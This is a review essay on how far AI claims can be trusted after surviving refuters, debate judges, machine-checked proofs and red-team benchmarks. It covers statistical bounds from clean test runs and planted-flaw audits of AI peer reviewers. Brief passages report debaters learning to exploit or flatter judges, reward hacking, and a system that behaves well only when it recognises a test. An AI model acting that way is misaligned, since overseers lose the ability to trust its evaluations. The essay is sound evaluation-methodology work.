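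Fragile arguments lose even when they are correct, because the protocol can't distinguish them from false ones. Stability also affects how clearly the honest side wins. The honest proposer's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. With three levels, that is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/100,000,000 for ρ = 100, which would be very hard to detect in a real training run.

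The result is a theorem, not an experimental finding, and an earlier version had an error in its definition of stability that has since been corrected. It is still relevant to how to run a falsification test. A claim survives an ordinary test if nobody can find the flaw, but under prover–estimator debate it loses if nobody can assess its parts. The proposer therefore has to supply an argument that holds up under some doubt about each part.

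### Whether the refuter finds the flaw

Every faulty program has an input that breaks it, so researchers can measure how often a refuter finds one. In February 2025, Sinha and colleagues reported that the best agents, including OpenAI's o3-mini, found one for under 9% of the programs in REFUTE, their benchmark of 324 incorrect programs from the contest site Codeforces. The benchmark leaves out programs that a simple random search could break. Yet the agents' ratings implied that they could solve up to 48% of the problems from scratch.

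Sinha and colleagues estimated the 48% from the model's contest rating r and each problem's difficulty rating p, taking the chance of solving a problem as 1/(1 + 10^((p − r)/400)). They also preferred faulty programs that looked hard to break, which widened the gap. But they showed that not knowing the right answer wasn't the main obstacle. When they gave o3-mini a correct program to compare with the faulty one, its success rate rose only from 8.6% to 9.3%.

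These figures are now out of date. In *Beyond Problem Solving*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities on UOJ-Bench, a collection of problems and programs from a Chinese contest site. They separated overt faults, which the site's standard tests catch, from covert faults, which those tests miss. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Problems solved | Overt faults exposed | Covert faults exposed |
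|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.8 | 61.4 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 25.6 | 50.7 | 36.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4 | 31.1 | 20.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 | 12.1 | 9.0 |

All eight models in the comparison exposed faults more often than they solved problems, the reverse of what REFUTE found. This doesn't establish that refuting is easier, because the solving test used a wider set of problems, including the site's own contests, which are known to be extremely difficult. But the result does suggest that the gap in REFUTE reflected the models and problems of its time rather than a general law.

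Success rates on covert faults have risen quickly since then. By October 2026, Deng and colleagues had run newer models on the same 1,046 programs. On a single attempt without tools, Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67.1% and GPT-5.5 broke 77.0%. Their set-up seems comparable to the earlier one, because GPT-OSS-120B scored 20.2% in one and 20.1% in the other. These programs are probably harder to break than most of REFUTE's, only 42 of which had covert errors by Xu and colleagues' count.

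Extended reasoning seems to account for much of a refuter's success. In *CodeHacker*, DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of its targets with reasoning on and 23.8% with it off. The researchers say that breaking a program is often no easier than solving the problem, since both require understanding the algorithm and its limits.

Repeated attempts help too. Given up to 100 tries, Gemini 3 Pro broke 93 of 100 sampled programs with covert faults. Xu and colleagues inspected the failures by hand and found mostly subtle errors that only a very specific input exposes, and programs that make random choices, for which even an expert would struggle to build a counterexample. They also ran the refuters on 5,060 programs that had passed every known test. With repeated attempts, GPT-OSS-120B broke over 10%. The sample favoured problems where people had often found faults before, so the rate for accepted programs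 in general is probably lower.

A refuter can also suspect a flaw without being able to show it. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, a small Qwen model judged 87.6% of the programs with covert faults to be wrong, but produced a breaking input for only 10.9%. On a second collection, in which a third of the programs were correct, about 65% of its verdicts were right, no better than if it had called every program wrong. GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict on 90.8% of that collection's harder programs and produced breaking inputs for 92.0% of the faulty ones.

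A diagnosis of a bug can be correct even when the input meant to demonstrate it fails to break the program. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of ARBITER's written diagnoses. ARBITER's input broke the program 71.6% of the time when the diagnosis was correct, and 10.3% of the time when it was wrong or empty. A judge who accepts only breaking inputs will therefore reject some correct diagnoses, but does not have to decide which diagnoses to believe.

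### Whether the judge can check the flaw

Checking a refuter's case is easy if the judge is a script that runs a program. It is harder if the case is an argument in words, because a persuasive objection can be false.

Many experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which judges did worse with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out. But consultancy is a weak baseline. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that debate did not consistently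 beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

Carro and colleagues ran new experiments with 507 people and several AI judges. The judges chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic, by design. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

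This is evidence that debate can correct people, but guessing would score 50%, so many judges still believed a false statement. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with p = 1.0 that rise is not good evidence of transfer.

Results for the AI judges were mixed. With no prior belief imposed on it, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance (p = 0.068). Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. The AI judges started out much more accurate than the people, so debate had fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to overturn.

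*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. On code and logic tasks with checkable answers, debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of a critic with a weaker judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the other two, debate had no effect, and the judges checked far less once a critic had spoken. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit. This is encouraging for falsification tests, which often have only one round of attack, but only if the judge still checks claims after hearing the critic.

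A judge can also be swayed by things unrelated to the truth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that when debaters spoke in turn, the judge significantly favoured whoever spoke second. In most falsification tests the refuter speaks second, so a judge with this bias might accept too many refutations. The debaters also tended to choose positions that matched the judge's stated outlook rather than their own prior beliefs.

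Training can make agents better at misleading the judge, because they practise on it. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training through debate improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment that year, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than a standard method that uses AI feedback. So debate can improve training even with an imperfect judge, though a judge who assesses arguments in words is still much easier to mislead than one who runs a program.

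### Survival and machine-checked proof

A machine-checked proof doesn't depend on anyone's skill at finding flaws. People and AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs in the programming language Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If the proof passes, the formal statement is true, so a refuter would not find a counterexample even with ten times the budget. A larger budget might still produce a counterexample to a claim that has only survived attempts to refute it.

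Lean can settle refutations in the same way. In *Learning to Disprove* (2026), one language model reasons in ordinary language to propose a counterexample, and a second model writes a formal proof that the counterexample works. Lean then checks the proof, so loose or wrong reasoning by the first model can't get a false counterexample accepted.

A refuter can still challenge whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that a program sorts lists and writes the formal claim as "for every input list, the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and Lean would accept a correct proof that it does. A refuter only needs to show that the program returns an empty list when given 3, 1, 2. The author can repair the statement by also requiring the output to contain exactly the same items as the input.

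A statement of the form used earlier, H(x) ⟹ P(x) for every x, is also true if no x meets the condition H. For example, one can prove that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. The refuter's best move against such a statement is to ask the proposer for one example that meets the condition.

Sinha and colleagues point out that most claims can't be completely formalised, and it is hard to imagine a Lean statement that captures everything an epidemiologist means by "people with more vitamin D are less depressed". Where a formal statement does exist, a second model can translate it back into ordinary language so that the author can compare the translation with the original claim. The author still has to notice any difference, and a missing condition is easy to overlook in a translation that otherwise reads correctly.

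## What surviving a test is worth

Most of AI agents' claims have no machine-checked proof, so people who want to rely on them have to judge how much weight to give to their surviving a test. Philosophers of science argued about this long before AI agents existed. Some hold that passing a test makes a claim more probable, and others that it only shows how well the claim has been tested.

### Corroboration and severity

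Popper took the second view. When judging a hypothesis, he wrote, we should assess "what tests, what trials, it has withstood" instead of discussing how probable it is. He called what a theory gains by passing tests corroboration. A scientist states how well corroborated a theory is by reporting which tests it has passed so far and how hard they were to pass.

Counting the tests a claim has passed doesn't measure how well corroborated it is. People have seen many black crows and made far fewer measurements of the electron's charge, but Karl Popper considered Robert Millikan's value for that charge better corroborated than "all crows are black", because each measurement could easily have shown such a precise number to be wrong. Similarly, "this program answers every legal input correctly within one second" gains more corroboration from passing a hard test than "this program usually works"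 does, though it is less likely to be true.

Popper never worked out a satisfactory measure of how severe a test is. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has tried to supply one. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets two conditions for data to support a hypothesis H:

1. H agrees with the data.
2. With high probability, H would not have passed the test so well if H were false.

The probability in the second condition is the severity with which H has passed. Telling a refuter to try its hardest adds severity only if it makes the refuter more likely to find a flaw, because Mayo doesn't consider a sincere effort to find flaws enough.

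In one of her examples, a hundred measurements of the temperature of a body of water average 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of 1 degree. If the true temperature were 150, about 98% of such averages would be below 152, so the claim "above 150" passes with severity 0.98. With the same data and test, the claim "above 151" passes with severity 0.84, and "above 153" with only 0.16.

How severely a surviving program has been tested depends on the claim being tested. A refuter that runs a program only on small inputs may severely test whether the answers are right but barely test whether the program is fast enough on the largest inputs.

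According to *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity*, experimenters can apply Mayo's definition of severity only if they know all the alternative hypotheses in advance. This is a serious difficulty for tests of agents, because nobody can list every way a large program might be wrong. Mayo recommends testing for one kind of error at a time, which makes the problem manageable but leaves untested any kind of error that nobody thought of. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* objects that someone who keeps the same severity threshold while collecting more and more data is not guaranteed to settle on the right answer, so the threshold has to rise with the sample size.

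### How far survival moves the odds

Someone deciding whether to run a program usually wants a probability all the same. Bayes' theorem gives one from three numbers: the probability that the item was sound before the test, the refuter's detection rate d and its false-alarm rate f. A sound item survives if the refuter doesn't wrongly reject it, which has probability 1 − f. A flawed item survives if the refuter misses the flaw, which has probability 1 − d. Therefore

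odds of soundness after survival = odds before × (1 − f) / (1 − d),

where the odds are the probability that the item is sound divided by the probability that it is flawed.

Suppose a refuter detects 71% of flawed claims (d = 0.71) and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones (f = 0.10). If it examines 100 sound and 100 flawed claims, 90 sound and 29 flawed claims survive. Survival multiplies the odds that a claim is sound by 90/29, or about 3.1, and a surviving claim has a 76% chance of being sound. If the refuter detects only 30% of flaws, 70 flawed claims survive alongside the 90 sound ones. The factor falls to about 1.3 and the probability to 56%, only slightly above the 50% before the test.

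The table shows how the result depends on the starting probability, with f = 0.10 throughout.

| Probability sound before the test | After survival, d = 0.30 | After survival, d = 0.71 | After survival, d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | 26% | 67% |
| 50% | 56% | 76% | 95% |
| 90% | 92% | 97% | 99% |

Survival is much stronger evidence when the refuter misses very few flawed claims. With f still at 0.10, raising d from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the factor from 9 to 90. Removing all false alarms from the refuter with d = 0.71 increases it only from 3.1 to 3.4. False alarms mainly weaken the evidence from rejections. A rejection by that refuter multiplies the odds that the claim is flawed by d/f, or 7.1, but if a judge filters out every false alarm, a rejection is conclusive.

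A script that runs contest programs comes close to such a judge, so f is about zero and the factor is 1/(1 − d). At the detection rates Deng and colleagues measured, surviving a test by GPT-5.5 (81.5%) would multiply the odds by about 5.4, and surviving one by ARBITER (62.7%) by 2.7. The best agents of early 2025 had detection rates under 9%, so surviving their tests would multiply the odds by at most 1.1. These factors apply only to programs whose faults are about as hard to find as those in the collections used to measure d.

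### The objection from prior probability

Unlike the odds formula, severity doesn't need a starting probability, and critics who favour Bayes' theorem count this against it. *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* (Dethier, 2025) reviews the dispute using an example like one from the philosopher Colin Howson. A disease affects one person in a thousand, and a test for it is wrong for 5% of people with the disease and 5% of those without it. Someone chosen at random tests positive.

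A hypothesis can pass a seemingly severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false, and still probably be false. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test is positive for 95% of people who have it and negative for 95% of people who don't. Out of 100,000 people, about 95 with the disease would test positive, and so would about 4,995 without it. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 2% chance of having the disease. Similarly, if a refuter had the same error rates and only one in 1,000 of an agent's claims were true, about 98% of the claims that survived would be false.

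Howson concluded that Mayo's kind of statistics is unsound. Mayo replies, among other things, that it was never meant for this case, where the frequency of the disease is known. She says a statistician should use that frequency, and that hypothesis tests are for questions where no such frequency exists. Dethier finds this reply clearly correct, because the founders of the method and modern textbooks make the same distinction.

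The critics can still object that people want to know how probable a hypothesis is, whatever the method was meant for. Mayo answers that scientists want to know how well a hypothesis has been tested. Dethier doesn't consider this decisive but finds support for it in the theory of knowledge. Someone with one of 10,000 lottery tickets can be 99.99% sure of losing, but would be just as sure if the ticket were the winner. Many philosophers therefore deny that the holder knows the ticket will lose. An agent with an excellent record raises the same problem. Its next claim is very probably sound even before anyone checks it, but we would be just as confident in the claim if it were the rare exception.

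Mayo (1997), in *Response to Howson and Laudan*, also uses the example against her critics. Mary is a student from a population in which 99.9% are not ready for college. Students who are ready always pass an admissions test, and 5% of those who aren't ready pass too. Mary passes. Bayes' theorem, applied to the whole population, still gives a 98% probability that she is not ready. The conclusion would have been the same if she had failed, so she never had a chance to show that she was ready. If she had come from a population where half the students were ready, the same pass would have made it very probable that she was ready.

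Dethier thinks this shows that both sides can construct awkward cases, and doubts it will persuade a committed Bayesian. A Bayesian can reply that Mary's starting probability doesn't have to come from her neighbours.

For tests of agents, the disagreement matters less than it might seem. If someone has checked a random sample of an agent's claims on similar tasks, both sides would use the share that were sound as the starting probability, because it is a known frequency. For an unusual claim with no such sample, a tester can report d and f and let readers supply their own starting odds. A tester who reports "76% likely to be sound" should also state that the figure assumes even starting odds.

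### A run without failures

Tests of behaviour often consist of many attempts to make an agent fail, and sometimes none succeeds. Let p be the probability that a single attempt produces a failure. If the attempts are independent, the probability that n attempts all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

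The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

Three hundred clean trials put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. Ten clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of about one in four, even though they might look reassuring in a demonstration.

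The 95% means that if the failure rate were at or above the bound, at least 95% of such runs would have shown a failure. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound. In Mayo's terms, the claim "the failure rate is below 1%" has passed with a severity of about 0.95.

The bound applies only to the kind of trial that produced it. The program about cows answered all 2,000 of ARBITER's random inputs correctly, which puts its rate of wrong answers on such inputs below 0.15%. That result could not rule out failure on a very unusual input, and the program later failed on one.

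### The evidential ceiling

An upper bound doesn't show how much a clean run should change anyone's mind. Kaur addresses this by comparing the hypothesis that a system produces harmful outputs at an elevated rate p with the hypothesis that it produces them at an acceptable rate rp, where r is less than 1. In most of the examples, r is 0.5, because a 50% cut in harm is the reduction most often claimed in safety reports.

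The evidential ceiling of an evaluation is the largest factor by which one result could move the odds between these hypotheses, within a fixed budget. There is one ceiling for evidence of acceptable risk and another for evidence of elevated risk. Kaur measures both in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. For a fixed set of n prompts, the strongest possible evidence of acceptable risk is a run with no harmful outputs at all. It multiplies the odds of acceptable risk by

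[(1 − rp) / (1 − p)]ⁿ.

The same survival formula applies here, with the whole set of prompts as the refuter. Its detection rate is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of seeing at least one harmful output from a system with the elevated rate, and its false-alarm rate is 1 − (1 − rp)ⁿ. Relabelling or combining the results afterwards can't raise the ceiling, because it adds no information about the system.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A clean run on it multiplies the odds of acceptable risk by about 14 if the elevated rate is 1%, but by only 1.3 if the elevated rate is 0.1%. A clean run is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because the harm is more likely to be absent from the test even at the elevated rate.

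A tester needs about ln K / (p(1 − r)) clean prompts to multiply the odds by K. The table gives Kaur's exact figures for r = 0.5.

| Factor wanted | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How large a factor to require should depend on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds that the risk is acceptable and considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Release then makes sense only if those odds reach 100 to 1, so the last row applies. With a limit of 100,000 prompts, a clean run cannot double the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1 in 70,000. For harms that rare, Kaur advises developers to stop asking for bigger benchmarks and to rely on other kinds of evidence.

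### When one failure outweighs a clean run

A single harmful output can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean run. Kaur finds that the two carry equal weight when the elevated rate is about

ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)).

For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, this crossing rate is 0.133%, or about 1 in 750. One harmful output is stronger evidence than a clean run if the rate is below this, and weaker evidence if it is above. The next table gives the factors for 520 prompts, converted from Kaur's figures in bits.

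| Elevated rate | No harmful outputs | One harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 towards acceptable | 6.8 towards acceptable |
| 0.5% | 3.7 towards acceptable | 1.8 towards acceptable |
| 0.1% | 1.3 towards acceptable | 1.5 towards elevated |
| 0.01% | 1.03 towards acceptable | 1.9 towards elevated |

Kaur uses the strength of clean runs above the crossing rate to answer people who dismiss benchmarks, but the top two rows show that this argument needs care. In 520 prompts, a system should produce about five harmful outputs at an elevated rate of 1%, and between two and three at the acceptable rate. Seeing only one harmful output therefore points towards acceptable risk, as a clean run does. The elevated rate must be between about 0.13% and 0.27% for one harmful output to point towards elevated risk and a clean run to be stronger evidence the other way.

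A harmful output that others can reproduce also shows that the system is capable of producing it, whatever the rate, while a clean run can't establish that the system is incapable of it. For some harms, a single occurrence may be all that matters.

### Why a high attack success rate is not enough

An attacker that changes its approach in response to what it sees can provide much more evidence than a fixed set of prompts. Kaur extends the ceiling to such attackers by replacing the two harm rates with q₁, the probability that the attacker succeeds against a system with elevated risk, and q₀, the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If n independent attacks all fail, the odds of acceptable risk grow by

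[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]ⁿ.

If an attacker has q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one failed attack gives a factor of 9. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that for harms that occur at a rate of 0.1%. But if q₀ is 0.85, one failed attack gives a factor of only 1.5, and even five give a factor below 9. If both probabilities are 0.9, the factor is exactly 1. This attacker succeeds 90% of the time, but it is equally likely to fail against either kind of system, so a failure is probably luck. These numbers are illustrative, and Kaur did not measure them on real attackers.

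A published attack success rate is usually one number. It could be close to q₁, close to q₀ or a mixture of the two, depending on which systems the attacker faced. The rate also depends on what the scorer counted as a success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such rates validly measure a system's safety or an attack's effectiveness and concludes, in Kaur's summary, that the conditions for comparing systems rarely hold.

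To estimate q₁, a tester can run the attacker on a reference system known to have the weakness. Laboratories often build such systems, but according to Kaur they almost never report how often the attack works on them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a system known to be acceptable. The replays by Mao and colleagues came close to measuring both. Removing the suspected weakness lowered the attacks' success rate by 36 points on average, so the attacks distinguished agents with the weakness from those without it.

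The n in the formula counts whole attacks. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each written in response to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial needs a different operator or random seed, and nothing can carry over from the first. Counting every message as a trial would turn a factor of 9 into 9¹⁰⁰. Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour.

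### Eight test suites

Kaur applied the arithmetic to eight widely used suites, the largest with 2,100 items. If a system's harm rate is 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of seeing no harmful output below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have that many. At a harm rate of 0.1%, it takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the suites has. A system with that rate would produce no harmful output on AdvBench 59% of the time, and none on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time.

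Showing that one system is safer than another is harder than bounding the failure rate of a single system. If a new version cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, AdvBench has a 23% chance of producing a statistically significant difference, and the largest suite has a 59% chance. Reaching an 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each version.

This audit uses only the size of each suite and assumes the harm rates, so it doesn't show how well any suite's prompts expose harm. Two of the eight suites aren't designed to elicit harm. XSTest checks whether models refuse safe requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit is still good evidence that suites of a few hundred or a few thousand prompts are too small to rule out rare harms, because that conclusion holds for prompts of any quality.

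In the same paper, Kaur also compared the content of prompts from two of the suites with that of 9,089 real user requests. The suites' prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the requests. A clean run bounds the rate of harm for prompts like those in the suite, and applying that bound to real users requires evidence that the two rates are related. However, the requests came from ordinary use, so the suites might still resemble what real attackers send.

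### How the assumptions can fail

The formulas treat the prompts as nearly independent, but test suites often contain many variations on a few templates. If a system refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within groups. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent ones. A clean run would then put the upper bound on the harm rate near 2% instead of 0.6%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide, but such dependence always makes a clean run more likely, and so less informative.

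Anthropic's 2023 report on its model Claude 2 doesn't give enough detail to work out how often the model's responses were harmful. The company tested 328 prompts and found a harmful response to four of them, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But it sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which is the figure that matters to users, since they receive individual responses. Kaur looked at nine public reports on leading models and found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful cases and trials.

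The scoring rule must also stay fixed, because it defines what counts as harm. A stricter rule that also counts borderline outputs makes harm more common, so testers need fewer prompts to find it. Suppose a system gives complete instructions for a weapon once in 100,000 prompts and partial instructions once in 1,000. A tester could feasibly run enough prompts to check for partial instructions. But a clean result would support a claim about complete instructions only if systems that give complete instructions also give partial ones much more often, and that would need separate evidence. A clean result is also weaker evidence if the judge misses harmful outputs. If it overlooks half of them at random, 300 clean trials bound the true rate near 2% instead of 1%.

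The choice of two hypotheses is probably the weakest point. Mayo warns against treating data as good evidence for a hypothesis just because a chosen rival fits much worse. One white swan refutes "all swans are black" and fits "90% of swans are white", but it hardly supports that figure, since almost any other percentage would also allow a white swan.

Kaur's comparison has the same limitation. A clean run on AdvBench favours a harm rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of 14, but a system with a 0.5% rate would produce a clean run only 7% of the time, and still lower rates fit the result better. The number of prompts needed also depends on which rates are compared. If the elevated rate is 1% and "acceptable" means half of that, a clean run needs about 458 prompts to favour the acceptable rate by a factor of 10. If "acceptable" means a tenth of the elevated rate, it needs about 255. A tester who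 picks the two rates after seeing the result can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

More seriously, both explanations being compared may be wrong. A system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then. That hypothesis predicts a run without failures as strongly as the hypothesis that the system is safe, so even a million prompts without a failure would not help to tell them apart.

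## How to measure what a refuter misses and wrongly rejects

How much surviving a refuter should raise the odds that a claim is sound depends on the refuter's detection rate and false-alarm rate, but ordinary use reveals neither. If a refuter finds nothing wrong with a research paper, either the paper is sound or the refuter missed something, and the verdict doesn't show which. To measure the two rates, a tester needs items whose flaws are already known, usually because they were planted.

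### The method of planted flaws

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used this method on AI systems that review scientific papers. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all posted online too recently for any of the models to have trained on them.
2. An AI agent inserted errors of four types: in citations, in numbers, in mathematics and in general consistency. Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant forms. A subtle mathematical error was a wrong sign on a minor term, and a blatant numerical error was a set of percentages adding up to more than 100.
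3. They spread a paper's twelve errors over three copies, because few real papers contain twelve such errors at once. This gave 357 errors in all, as one paper had too few equations to tamper with.
4. Twelve reviewing systems wrote reviews of the copies.
5. Three judge models from different companies compared each review with the list of inserted errors and decided by majority which ones the review had found.
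6. The systems also reviewed an untouched copy of each paper, and a separate set of checks decided whether the faults they reported there were real.

The detection rate d is measured on the flawed copies, and the false-alarm rate f should be measured on the untouched ones. Skepthical, a reviewing system that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 with long, detailed instructions found 61.3% and 81.1%.

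Claude Code found 61.0% of the astrophysics errors with the detailed instructions, but only 28.8% with the same model and tools and a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report. With the short prompt it read the paper and replied, while with the detailed instructions it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the papers' claims. A detection rate therefore applies to the whole harness, including the prompt, and a tester who changes the prompt has to measure it again.

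Detection rates also differ widely between types of error, which the overall rate doesn't show. With the detailed instructions, Claude Code found 91.1% of the numerical errors in astrophysics but only 26.7% of the citation errors. It could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. Skepthical, which has to fetch and read them, found 46.7% of the citation errors. Surviving Claude Code's review is therefore much better evidence about a paper's arithmetic than about its citations.

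### A hundred errors in ten psychology papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. Litvak first listed 62 kinds of error, from statistical mistakes to unjustified causal claims, and used the list to create the planted errors. Several versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini reviewed the papers, as did two commercial tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. A model then judged whether each review comment precisely matched a planted error.

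The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors at 30 cents per paper. Refine.ink caught 57 at about $50 per paper, and Reviewer3 caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

These numbers depend heavily on how hard Litvak made the errors to find. The models soon found the first set, and Litvak went through several rounds to produce subtler ones. The same reviewers would have scored much higher on the first set. Litvak also warns against drawing conclusions from differences of a few errors between systems.

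### Flaws of omission

The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting something the paper needed. From one paper, Litvak removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure, manipulation and exclusion, which guard against selective reporting. A careful human reviewer would probably have asked about them.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied the same weakness in medicine. AI "scribes" draft doctors' notes from recorded consultations, and a second model can check each note against the transcript. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each an intact note and a copy with one error. They then measured how reliably a judge model scored the flawed copy below the intact one, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect. Across eight judge designs, the result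 was between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was a missing fact.

The proposed explanation is that the question "is anything missing?" gives the model no text to check. Rewording the question, taking votes and automatically optimising the prompt all failed to produce usable detection. Detection improved when the model listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the intact ones, and another caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%.

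The detection rate is still low, but the result suggests giving a refuter a list of what a sound item should contain. The list comes from the transcript for a medical note and could come from a reporting checklist for a psychology paper, though Litvak did not test the latter. Doctors do not seem to share the weakness. In an earlier experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, they caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

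Omissions are also hard to plant. In the notes that Fox and colleagues used, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place, so deleting one sentence often left the fact in the note. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, only 71 passed a check by other models. In the rest, the fact was usually still somewhere in the note, or the note no longer read naturally. A tester who skips this check may count a miss when nothing was omitted. Litvak checked only some of the 100 errors by hand, so one or two of the seven uncaught omissions may not have been real.

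### Why the rates differ so much

Two other tests used planted flaws in machine-learning research. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took plans for experiments from published papers and made a second version of each with one flaw in the method. Half of the changes altered less than 2% of the text. A model saw both versions and had to choose the sounder one. It got credit only if it chose correctly in both orders, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

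*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) tested its reviewing agent on 115 papers, each with one planted error that made a finding, result or conclusion illogical. The table compares the highest detection rates from the four studies.

| Items | What counted as a detection | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning papers, four errors per copy | The review mentions the error | 81.1% |
| Two versions of an experiment plan | The model picks the sound one in both orders | 78–79% |
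| Psychology papers, ten errors each | The review mentions the error | 71% |
| Astrophysics papers, four errors per copy | The review mentions the error | 70.6% |
| One version of an experiment plan at a time | The model scores the flawed one lower | 68.8% |
| Research papers, one logical error each | The review lists the error as a weakness | 27% |

Part of the gap comes from the strength of the refuters. ProReviewer runs on a small model with 8 billion parameters. The best competing method in that test used an open model about fifty times as large and found 21%. Fang and colleagues did not run their test on GPT-5.5 or the strongest Claude models, so the 27% doesn't show how hard these errors would be for a leading model.

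The measured miss rate also depends on what counts as a detection. Fang and colleagues found that ProReviewer had recorded some of the errors in its working log but left them out of the final review. The test counted these as misses. That is the right choice if authors or editors will see only the review, but someone trying to improve the agent needs to know that it did find the errors.

All the models did 4 to 19 percentage points worse when they rated plans separately than when they compared two versions side by side. Claude Opus 5 scored 68.8% on separate ratings and was right in 86–88% of single side-by-side comparisons. Guessing would score 50% on either test. A refuter in real use has no sound version of the plan to compare against, so the separate ratings are the better guide to how it would perform.

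Hints also raise the score. On a set of harder pairs, Ebadian and colleagues told the models that one of the two plans contained a flaw, which raised accuracy, and naming the category of flaw, such as data leakage, raised it much further. Instructions that describe the kind of error the tester planted have the same effect in a falsification test. The measured rate then applies only to cases where someone already knows what to look for.

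Lastly, the testers selected their items differently. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that were easy for a panel of models, much as Litvak discarded the first set of errors. Removing easy items helps rank strong models, but it lowers every score by an arbitrary amount. A refuter that scores 80% on one of these tests may be no better than one that scores 60% on another.

### Counting false alarms

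Litvak's study provides no false-alarm rate. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked whether those that matched no planted error pointed to real faults in the original papers. The systems that caught more errors generally also made more comments, so some of their advantage may come from commenting more.

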